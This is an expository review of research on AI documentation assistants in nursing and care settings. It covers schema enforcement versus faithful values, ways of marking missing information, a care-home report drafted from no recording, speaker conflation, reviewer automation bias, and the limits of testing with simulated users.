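Programs that exchange forms usually rely on a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and the kind of value each may contain. Schema enforcement restricts the model at each step so that it can write only output that fits the schema. This prevents missing fields and text where a number should be, but the model still generates the number. For example, a schema that requires a temperature between 30 and 45 °C would block 376 but accept an invented average of 37.6.

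Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, show how widely validity and faithfulness can differ. They prompted three small models to improve the wording of 70 admission notes, written by nurse practitioners at a Taiwanese hospital, without adding, deleting or changing clinical facts. Each model processed every note six times, three with schema enforcement and three with only a written description of the format.

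Without enforcement, the least reliable model still produced unusable output for 19% to 21% of the notes after a second attempt. With enforcement, all 630 outputs were valid at the first attempt. But the typical edited note kept only 33%, 43% or 70% of the original's numbers, depending on the model. Enforcement reduced this share for one of the models.

Some of these losses may be harmless, such as "2 days" becoming "two days", and no clinician checked the notes. The models were also small enough to run on a desktop computer, so the percentages don't reliably predict how larger models would perform. The results do show that a hospital could see a validity rate of 100% while its notes were losing doses and test results.

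Larger models have a similar gap between valid output and correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text and from transcripts of documents and meetings. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the correct answer exactly. The scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", so the true share of false values is below 20.2%.

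*ExtractBench* (2026) found that values were sometimes less accurate when the software enforced the schema. One likely reason is that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a difficult field or leave it empty.

### Guess, leave blank or mark as missing

Suppose a nurse dictates a handover for a patient, Mr Abe, without mentioning allergies. The form has a field for allergies, and the assistant can handle the missing information in three ways.

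| Treatment | What the form shows | What the next nurse may conclude | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | "No known allergies" | Someone asked, and he has none | She gives him a drug that he is allergic to |
| Leave blank | Nothing | He has none, nobody asked, or the assistant missed it | She reads silence as "no" |
| Mark as missing | "Allergies not mentioned" | She needs to find out | Staff ignore the marks if there are too many |

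Guessing is the most dangerous because it hides the fact that information is missing. The form's design can strongly affect how often models guess. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models questions they could not answer. One test asked them to describe how people had reacted to a social-media post, showing them that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not what the replies said. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form with required fields.

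| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In a form with "insufficient evidence" | In a form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 went from almost never inventing a reaction to always inventing one, even though it had the same information each time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided this mostly by refusing to fill in the form, which would halt a hospital's software but leave no false entry. Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer people's feelings made no difference when the field was required. This supports the decision in Taipei not to rely on tighter prompts.

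Usman's second test involved customer-support calls without transcripts. When the form required GPT-5.5 to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it chose one in all 20 trials. When the form required a quotation from the customer, it wrote that none was available. A free-text field allows such an answer, but a closed list allows it only if the designer includes an option for it. A compulsory list of causes in an incident report would create the same problem if it had no "not known" option. Usman expects incident reports and medical records to show the same pattern but did not test them. The models differ so much that a hospital would need to test the one it plans to use, on its own form.

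Leaving a field blank avoids a false statement, but the reader cannot tell why it is blank. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) illustrates how easily "no" is confused with missing information. Two models read hospital discharge summaries and answered 17 questions about each, such as whether the patient had a cognitive impairment. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not documented". Murin worded the instructions in three ways and compared the answers.

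Agreement between the wordings was moderate. The typical kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger one. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin combined "no" with "not documented". The models were fairly consistent about what was present, but a change of wording could change their answer from "not documented" to "no".

If missing information is marked as missing, readers can distinguish it from a normal result. In six sections of the Taipei prompts, the model must write a phrase such as "No radiology reports available" if it finds nothing. However, the radiology prompt asks for important abnormalities, and the model is to use that phrase if "such findings are unavailable". A model could apply this to a normal X-ray and report that no X-ray exists. The phrase could also be false if the radiology system had failed to respond. It would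 be safer for the program to write the phrase, because the program can distinguish an empty record from a failed connection.

It also matters where missing information is marked. Yang and colleagues' form listed missing or unclear information in a separate field. This list is useful to an editor, but a nurse who turns straight to the medication section may never see it. NARRATE's cues instead appear where the missing information belongs.

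A dictated handover has no database to query, so the model has to work out what the nurse left out. Conway, Hada and colleagues tested this in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (2026), using 203 artificial handovers and a 27-item checklist that included allergies, falls risk and pain management. Two nurses labelled the transcripts, and the researchers kept the labels both agreed on. GPT-5.2 achieved an F1 of 0.85 in identifying which items the nurse had covered.

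Precision and recall of 85% are good, but the model would still produce many wrong marks. If a nurse covered 18 of the 27 items, the model would recognise about 15 of them and wrongly count about three of the other nine as covered. It would therefore mark nine items as missing, three of them wrongly, and overlook three real gaps. Nurses might soon stop reading the marks. A hospital could reduce the number of marks by limiting them to the most important items, such as allergies.

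A nurse may also say outright that she doesn't know something. GPT-5.2 found these statements with an F1 of 0.84, but there were so few that the true value could be between 0.63 and 1. It did much worse with uncertainty in general, such as "I think" or "later today", with an F1 of 0.41. The two nurses hardly agreed on which phrases counted as uncertain (kappa 0.12). As with Dr Ito's "probably", the form should keep the speaker's wording, so that "I think he's allergic to penicillin" does not become "penicillin allergy".

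After marking a gap, the assistant can ask the clinician for the missing fact, as in the loop that Cohen and colleagues tested. Sometimes nobody will know the answer. NARRATE requires supervisors to resolve every cue, and "not known after investigation" should count as a resolution. The completeness score should give that answer full credit, because otherwise a supervisor could score higher by naming a cause that nobody has established.

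## A care-home report written from no recording

An assistant can mark missing information only if some part of the system detects that it is missing. In *From Generic to Personalized*, Kletter and Koeszegi (2026) of TU Wien report an extreme case of undetected missing information. For 22 weeks, their assistant drafted care reports from recorded conversations in a residential care home. Once, the model had no transcript and wrote a report anyway.

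### From recorder to report

Care workers and residents talk while one helps the other to wash, dress or eat, and the useful facts come up in the middle of small talk. Hirschmanner, Grabler and colleagues tested a first prototype on four staged scenes with a training manikin. In the later version, care workers wear a recorder on their clothing. At a touchscreen, they assign each recording to a resident and indicate whether it is a conversation or a dictation made afterwards. The rest of the process has four steps:

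1. On a workstation at the university, a speech recogniser turns the German audio into text.
2. A second program separates the speakers and gives each a number, without knowing which one is the resident.
3. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters, writes a report of seven bullet points, the last of which is for additional observations.
4. The care worker edits the report in Word and transfers it to the home's documentation program.

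The system can also combine a week of daily reports into a weekly one. It uses the edited version of each daily report if there is one, so an error that nobody corrects in a daily report can reappear in the weekly one.

The project collected recordings from eight care workers and ten residents, but only two care workers evaluated reports, one 12 times and the other five. On average, they rated the reports' quality at 3.76 out of 5, rated the reports somewhat better than their own (3.47 out of 5) and considered 76% of the content usable.

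### The report with nothing behind it

One day the workstation ran out of memory during speech recognition. The later steps still ran, so the model received its instructions but no conversation. It produced generic statements, for example that the resident had no complaints, pain, unmet needs, or changes in behaviour, mood or independence.

The care worker gave this report 4 out of 5 for quality and 4 out of 5 compared with their own reports, judged 90% of it usable and added notably positive comments. The same care worker's other 11 reports averaged 3.9, 3.6 and 79%, so the report written without a recording scored above their average on all three measures. The care worker had evidently read at least part of it, because the final version differs from the draft by about 19 edits per 100 words, close to the median of 20 for all 17 reports.

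Kletter and Koeszegi's explanation is that the report contained no obvious errors. A reviewer compares a draft with what she remembers, and "no pain" matches her memory unless she remembers pain. Most such statements are also true on most days. If each of the five statements were true on 95% of days, independently of the others, all five would be true on about 77% of days (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and even a careful search for false statements on those days would find none.

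The statements would suit almost any resident, so the next shift learns nothing from them about this one. They are also hallucinated values, even when true, and "no pain" can mislead a colleague just as a guessed "No known allergies" can.

The instructions probably contributed to the failure. They asked for seven key points and described what counts as relevant to care, so the model had a set number of points to produce and a list of topics to draw on. Required fields had a similar effect in Usman's tests.

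Checking the transcript's length before running the model would have prevented the report. Transcripts in the project were about 200 lines long, so the program could block drafting from any transcript with fewer than, say, ten lines and display "No transcript available. Please dictate a report." It could also compare the time of the last transcribed word with the length of the recording to detect a recogniser that stops halfway.

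A stricter check would require every bullet point to refer to a line of the transcript, so every bullet point would fail if there were no transcript. Another part of Kletter and Koeszegi's system already uses a similar check, comparing drafted statements with the transcript and repairing unsupported ones.

Commercial products also describe events that are not in the recording. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes they audited included physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one case, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. A length check would not catch this, because the transcript was complete. The program would need to be told that the consultation took place by telephone and to remove the section.

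### When the care worker's words become the resident's

The most common serious fault was that information about the care worker entered the resident's report. The recorder picks up its wearer's voice most clearly, while residents often speak softly and against background noise. The program that separates the speakers therefore makes mistakes, and the model has to infer who said what. The first care worker reported this fault in six of their 12 evaluations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, reports a related problem, with 38% of the 141 users saying that AI scribes made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room.

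Kletter and Koeszegi distinguish two forms of the fault. Suppose a care worker, Jovana, says "My back is killing me today" while she helps Mrs Huber out of bed. A **mention** is explicit information about the care worker, such as "Care worker has back pain." A **conflation** mixes information about the care worker with information about the resident, as in "Mrs Huber reports back pain." The mention reveals something private about Jovana, but any reader can see that it is out of place. The conflation looks like a normal entry and could lead a doctor to prescribe a painkiller that Mrs Huber does not need.

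To help the model tell the speakers apart, the researchers gave it a profile of the first care worker, built automatically from 13 of that worker's earlier transcripts. The profile covered family, a pet, opinions about the weather, and signs of a heavy workload and exhaustion. It left out the names in the transcripts and got a spoken language wrong.

They then regenerated eight reports with the profile. They also tried a two-step method with and without the profile. In this method, the model first selects relevant passages and then writes the bullet points.

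| Version | Instances of care-worker information | Conflations, average share of lines | Edits per 100 words | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 21.4% | 70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| With profile | 10 | 10.7% | 106 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Two steps | 11 | 17.2% | 115 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Two steps with profile | 13 | 21.4% | 118 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

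The profile reduced the total by a third, and the reduction was in conflations, the more dangerous form. If each report had seven lines, which fits the published percentages, conflations fell from 12 to six while mentions rose from three to four. This result is promising but not conclusive, because there were only eight reports, all from one care worker, and they differed widely.

The profile also creates a privacy problem. An employer could learn from it that a care worker is exhausted, and some staff already worried that the recordings would let the organisation monitor them. In separate work on filtering private content out of care conversations, Kletter and Koeszegi found that such content concerns care workers as well as residents. They suggest letting care workers edit their own profiles. A short voice sample from each care worker would be less intrusive. It could help the program recognise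 who is speaking without storing anything about that person's family, though the sample is itself personal data.

### Why the scores favour the first draft

The last three columns of the table seem to show that the profile made the reports much worse. They compare each new draft with the final report that the care worker had approved. The first of these measures, the translation edit rate, is

edit rate = edits needed to turn the draft into the final report ÷ words in the final report

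It can exceed 1, or 100 edits per 100 words, when the draft contains a lot of text that has to be deleted. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two texts share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning.

The care worker produced the final report by editing the original draft, so every unchanged sentence raises that draft's score. If the original draft contains "Resident ate half of her lunch" and Jovana leaves the line as it is, the original scores perfectly on that line. A new draft with "Mrs Huber left about 50% of her midday meal" means the same but needs almost every word edited to match the final report, so it would score worse even if Jovana would have been equally happy with either.

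Kletter and Koeszegi therefore interpret the gap mainly as a sign that the care workers had changed little in the original drafts. It is still unknown whether the profile makes reports better or worse overall. Answering this would require care workers to edit or rate both kinds of draft without knowing which was which.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* by having six physicians in Seoul first write notes for 50 cases by hand. At least an hour later, the physicians edited the model's drafts for the same cases. The edited notes shared more wording with the drafts (0.83 on a related overlap score) than with the physicians' own notes (0.69). Five of the six physicians followed this pattern. So starting from a draft changes what people write, although independent raters preferred the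 edited notes to the handwritten ones.

Overlap scores also don't measure how important a change is. Changing "no pain" to "pain" reverses the meaning but counts as a single edit. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that these scores don't show which content a clinician changed.

### Noticing a fault and correcting it

The care workers' ratings are not a reliable guide to their edits either.

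| Report | Quality (of 5) | Usable share | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First care worker, no transcript | 4 | 90% | 19 |
| First care worker, seventh evaluation | 4 | 100% | 118 |
| Second care worker, third evaluation | 3 | 40% | 9 |

The first care worker called one report completely usable and then rewrote it. The second considered less than half of another report usable but changed very little. If the final version went into the documentation, it included most of what the second care worker disliked. Kletter and Koeszegi cannot rule out that the care workers lacked the time to finish their edits, although they had been told to finish them.

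This weakens review as a safeguard, even if reviewers get better at spotting errors. Many systems rely on someone confirming the draft, as the Taipei hospitals do with handovers, but a confirmation does not show whether the report was good or the reviewer was too busy to repair it. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that time pressure makes review less thorough, particularly when a note looks good enough.

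Polished language may add to the problem. Many care workers in the home speak German as a second language, and Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that these workers may consider their own German inferior to the model's and hesitate to change its drafts. In support, they point out that the edited reports often contained spelling and grammatical errors that the drafts did not. These errors show that editing made the language less polished, but also that the care workers edited anyway. The researchers do not report asking the workers how confident they felt.

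The concern is still reasonable, because a care worker who corrects a false statement may leave a visible mistake in German under her own name. Buttons for deleting a bullet point or marking it as wrong would let her correct the content without writing German. She could also add a missing fact by dictation, which the system already accepts.

### How readily people follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Leaving "Mrs Huber reports back pain" in the report would be an error of commission. Writing the report without a transcript made errors of omission more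 likely, because the care worker would have had to add everything that had happened.

Experiments on diagnosis show how strong the bias can be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers reason to trust the rest.

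Evidence that includes nurses points in the same direction. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, wrong advice lowered accuracy, and people with more work experience were harder to mislead. Tajima also offers a simple model:

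error rate = how often people follow the AI × how often the AI is wrong

In Tajima's model, an AI must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% when a novice does a complex task. Tajima fitted the model to data from lay people predicting the outcomes of speed dates. The paper presents the threshold as illustrative, and a test on nurses is still to come.

Showing people a model's sources does not always stop them from accepting its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the model's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

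The researchers then looked at cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought a source supported the model's answer kept their own in only eight of 23 (34.8%). The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

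The result points to a risk in attaching transcript lines to a report. If the program has confused the speakers, the line "My back is killing me today" will appear to support "Mrs Huber reports back pain". The attached line still helps Jovana, who remembers saying it, but it could mislead a manager who was not there.

The physicians and radiologists in these experiments had to work out the right answer, whereas Jovana was in the room. Even so, a fluent draft might be harder to resist than a bare suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

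### What reviewers do catch

The first care worker noticed personal information in six reports, which is good evidence that review can work. But your own family or pet is easy to recognise in a report about someone else, and the same care worker did not notice that a report contained nothing from the conversation.

Song and colleagues found a similar strength. Their 50 drafts contained one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That rate may be optimistic, because all six had already written their own note on the case. Raters also scored the edited notes slightly lower than the untouched drafts for correctness (4.38 against 4.45) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34).

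Review can greatly reduce cruder errors, such as misheard words. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Statements invented by a language model may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas a misheard word often looks wrong on the page.

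Clinicians do not always accept an AI's draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on 919 messages from Dutch clinicians, who started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases. Even then, they kept more than 10% of its text in only 43% of the replies. A clinician answering a patient usually has something specific to say, so an unsuitable draft is easy to reject, but a care worker who has to file a routine report on every resident may welcome any acceptable text.

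Some invented details are medically plausible, so a reader can detect them only by checking the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary said that a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. A clinician checked the full record and found that the doctor had increased it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose.

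Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, including nurses. The 56 who used AI for documentation at least weekly said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line, and 64% of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less, though the association was modest (rank correlation −0.31). People probably overstate how much they check, so the true share may be lower than 70%.

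Checking also takes time that staff may not have. Tang, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 Chinese nurses who reviewed conversations between patients and a chatbot (*Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, 2026). The nurses described the review as extra work, and one worried about what patients would believe if she forgot to do it. All of them said that nurses remained responsible for quality.

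Omissions are the hardest errors to find, because there is no text to question. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them. A second language model is not a good substitute for a clinician. In the paper's own test, models scored a flawed note and a correct version of it. They favoured the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

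The model performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the two versions of this method flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and they wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete notes. Neither version would help without a transcript.

### Questions that make the reviewer remember

Kletter and Koeszegi propose strengthening review with occasional questions that prompt the care worker to recall details of the visit. They borrow the idea from "reflection machines", which other researchers had proposed for medical decision support. Kletter and Koeszegi recommend adapting the questions to each care worker but have not yet tested them.

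The proposal addresses the right weakness. Jovana may have seen Mrs Huber wince or push her plate away, and no recorder can capture that. Asking Jovana a question such as "What was different about Mrs Huber today?" could bring out information that neither the transcript nor a second model can supply. It also gives Jovana a reason to look beyond the statements in front of her.

Kletter and Koeszegi would ask during the review, when the draft is already on the screen, but it may be better to ask before the draft appears. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people are less likely to rely on an AI uncritically if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. If Jovana has already answered that Mrs Huber refused to get up and kept asking for her sister, she is more likely to object to a draft that records no change in mood. Her answer can also go straight into the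 report.

Answering the questions would take up some of the time the assistant saves. EMJ's *AI Speech Assistant Saves Nursing Time* reports that a speech assistant reduced documentation by about 15 minutes per morning shift. A care worker who spent 30 seconds answering a question about each of eight residents would use four minutes, more than a quarter of that saving. If the questions came daily, care workers would also soon give automatic answers such as "nothing special".

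A badly worded question could add errors. A language model that personalises the questions may draw on a conflated entry and ask a leading question, such as "Was her back still hurting when you left?" Open questions that mention no symptom are safer.

The program could ask the questions only when a report gives some cause for suspicion, such as containing nothing but negative statements or closely resembling the previous day's. The questions would then be rare enough to deserve attention, but their usefulness would still depend on working conditions. *From model failure to system harm* argues that meaningful oversight requires a clinician to be present and to have knowledge, room to think, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. The care worker who approved the empty report had been with the resident and could change any of it, but had no indication that the transcription had failed.

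## From simulated nurses to trials with real staff

The care-home report with no recording behind it was produced in real use, where the equipment could run out of memory and the reviewer had other work to do. Most tests of interview assistants include neither condition. Hashimoto and colleagues had a language model play the nurse, as did Hasegawa and colleagues, so the reliability of their scores depends on how closely the model imitates a real nurse.

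### Why developers start with simulators

Testing with simulated nurses saves staff time. Without simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues' 48 conversations would have required 16 nurses to do three interviews each, with another round after every change to a prompt. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) lists cost-effective testing as an advantage of simulated users, but adds that researchers have seldom compared them directly with people.

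Simulated interviews can also be repeated many times, because a simulated nurse does not remember earlier ones. A real nurse would already have thought about her answers by the second interview. Repeating interviews is especially useful when the assistant's underlying model changes. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) describe preparing an AI interviewer to ask people in Germany about migration when OpenAI released GPT-5, shortly before they were due to start. With prompts written for GPT-4o, the newer model lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that interviews became far too long, so the researchers stayed with the older model. A hospital could face the same problem if its supplier replaced a model, and rerunning a stored set of simulated interviews could reveal it within hours.

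The researchers in the career-interview test used simulated nurses mainly to spare real nurses the burden. Developers can ask a simulated nurse why she is leaving, in fifty different ways, without upsetting anyone. They can also make her difficult to interview. The *AInterviewer* platform lets researchers create artificial respondents to test how an interview performs in high-risk situations. Wuttke and colleagues instead had research assistants talk nonsense or try to sabotage the interview, and check the model's behaviour against a list of undesirable responses.

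Real nurses may have just finished a night shift, and a patient may call them away halfway through an answer. They may also refuse to take part or distrust their managers. None of this applies to simulated nurses, and Hashimoto and colleagues even instructed theirs to trust the assistant.

### More polite and more forthcoming than people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much this kind of omission matters in customer service. They gave 451 people 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and had them play the customer in a chat with an AI agent. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-4o, the model that played Hashimoto and colleagues' nurses, differed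 from people in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer all the relevant details at once. In a career interview, this would inflate the information yield, because the simulated nurse would volunteer details that the assistant would have to draw out of a real one. It may also hide hallucinated slots, because a model that creates slots from a vague answer such as "It's fine, I suppose" has to add much more that the nurse didn't say than one working from a long, detailed answer.

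Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When the researchers wrote a more lifelike persona prompt for GPT-5-mini, based on their findings, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its habits became more like people's, while others became less so. More capable models are not reliably better simulators either, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

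Detailed personas may help more. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found that simulated users were too wordy and polite, but they matched people better when the prompt included a user profile. In mathematics tutoring, the most useful part of the profile was the user's style, such as message length and how often the user asked for clarification. A nurse's persona could likewise specify that she answers in five words and dislikes talking about herself.

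Training a simulator on real conversations can make it convincing to human readers. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Across 333 comparisons, 16 volunteers rated its conversations almost as realistic as real ones and ranked those of GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, last. A classifier could still tell the trained model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time, so they may look plausible individually without being typical as a set. Hospitals would struggle to copy the method because it used almost 88,000 real conversations, and few hospitals are likely to have recorded their career interviews.

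Language models judge this realism poorly. GPT-4o-mini rated its own simulated customers as more coherent than real ones (4.98 against 4.52). In the customer-service experiment, GPT-5.1 also gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had talked to it did. Developers therefore shouldn't ask a simulated nurse how tiring or upsetting an interview was.

Ivey and colleagues checked their simulated interviews against people, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar check for each new setting. Developers would compare designs across many tasks in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the designs rank in the same order. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were also role-playing, so the gap between a simulated customer and one who has really lost money could be wider than the one they measured.

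### Simulated patients were a poor guide

The clearest warning comes from a study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, 1,298 people in the UK worked through scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each person.

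| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated people consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model named relevant conditions less often than the control group and were no better at choosing what to do. A developer who had tested only with simulated people would have expected much better results.

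The simulation also failed to show which scenarios would cause real people trouble. In scenarios where simulated people did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. There was no relationship between how well simulated and real people named conditions. The simulated people were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right course of action or none did.

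Part of the explanation is that people leave things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the real conversations and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant held information back on purpose to test the model's suggestions. A nurse might also hold information back if they suspect that the assistant is meant to identify people who want to resign.

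The comparison with career interviews is imperfect because these models were giving advice, and an assistant whose whole job is to ask questions should draw out more information. Newer models may also do better, although the researchers doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily carry over to real users. Still, the amount of information a career interview collects depends on how much the person chooses to say, which is what the simulated patients got wrong.

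Simulated tests are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. An assistant that asks a simulated day nurse about her night shifts has hallucinated a slot, which is a fault even though the nurse is simulated. The assistant may still make this error with a real nurse who gives it less information, even if it never does so in a hundred simulated interviews.

### Model interviewers with real people

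In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) made the fairest comparison so far between AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned 41 university students to chat with either a trained but non-expert person or a small language model, which ran on the researchers' own equipment and used an early version of the *AInterviewer* design. Both interviewers typed their questions into the same chat window and followed the same interview guide about asking for help with academic work.

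The assistant's interviews took about as long as the human interviewers', but it asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65% more text from each student. Students gave longer answers to individual questions from the human interviewers, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the answers were relevant in both groups. The experiment detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students it could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. In a career interview, asking twice as many questions would also double the assistant's chances to ask an unsupported one.

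Only students interviewed by the assistant skipped questions, 22 times in all. This could be a good sign, because nurses should feel free to skip questions, or it could mean the students were losing patience.

On the first day, the assistant repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. Guven and colleagues discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system. Discarding them is reasonable when comparing the quality of answers, but a safety trial would have to include them, because a nurse who booked that day would have had one of those interviews.

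*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested an assistant that asks customers what they want from new software. In 33 interviews, students played a customer who ran either a hair salon or a group of ski resorts. With a three-sentence prompt, the assistant fully obtained 60.9% of the requirements in the scenario and partly obtained another 12.8%. It made about as many mistakes as trained student interviewers had made in an earlier study, but the comparison was not randomized.

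A much longer prompt with detailed interviewing guidelines obtained fewer requirements, but only 10.4% of its questions introduced a new idea, such as a loyalty programme for the salon, compared with 15.3% for the short prompt. Korn and colleagues observe that these suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. A nurse may find it harder to dismiss the suggestion that she is unhappy than a salon owner would to turn down a loyalty programme.

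The evidence for MimiTalk, the rival system in the *SparkMe* study, is weaker than it looks. *MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) compared 121 of the system's interviews with 1,271 human-led interviews from MediaSum, a collection of broadcast transcripts. News guests and research volunteers differ in many ways besides who interviews them. When the interviews were matched for length and topic, the people interviewed by the assistant used less varied language (entropy was 0.24 lower), although theirs had been more varied before matching (7.10 against 6.91). Liu and Yu interpret the matched result as a sign of more focused answers, but the answers could equally have been less detailed. In a separate comparison involving ten academics, human interviewers heard more specific accounts of bad experiences, which are what a nursing manager most needs to hear about.

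Dropout is harder to judge because studies usually collect ratings only from the people who stayed. Of the 41 people who opened the link to Liu and Yu's usability test, 20 finished it. Wuttke and colleagues compared voice, typed chat and a free choice between the two among 571 respondents. People who completed the AI interview rated it at least as highly as an ordinary survey, but completion rates differed between the three groups. In the telephone survey by Leybzon and colleagues, 86% of those who completed it reported a neutral or positive experience. The people who most disliked these interviews may have left before they were asked to rate them. Barari and colleagues found a possible sign of this, as slightly more people dropped out at the chatbot's first request for more detail than in the standard survey.

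The complaints are often about basic usability. All eight students who tried the chatbot in Beltoft, Schneider-Kamp and Askegaard's *Interview Bot* said that it replied too slowly. Some found its messages, which averaged 118 words, hard to get through, and some asked it for one question at a time. In early tests of Wuttke and colleagues' voice interviewer, people said it interrupted them while they were still thinking. The career-interview system calls its model several times before each question, so its developers should also measure the delay, which a simulated nurse would not notice.

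None of these people were answering questions for their own employer.

### London and Kyoto

One project involving hospital staff is at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust in London, which employs more than 23,600 people. The only account of it here, Christodolo's *AI to scale qualitative research*, comes from the supplier, the digital agency Torchbox. It describes an AI interviewer that staff can talk to on their phones for five minutes in a break room. Torchbox wants to learn how staff find and use information so that it can design a new intranet. It hopes to reach night-shift workers and others who never have time for a research session.

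The account describes an experiment in progress. It does not give the number of staff who took part or any results, so it is evidence only of interest in the idea. The plan also shows that the setting affects what staff will discuss. A nurse could easily complain about an intranet in a break room, but would be unlikely to talk about resigning there if colleagues at the next table could hear.

*Clinical Barriers to Hands-Free, Eyes-Free Voice Input for Nursing Records*, by Nishida, Liu and colleagues, describes a small trial in which five nurses at Kyoto University Hospital recorded events by voice during eight procedures in a catheterization laboratory, where doctors guide thin tubes into the body. The nurses wore an earphone and dictated notes to Google Assistant, an older voice assistant that did not interview them. They also kept their usual handwritten record, which remained the official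 one.

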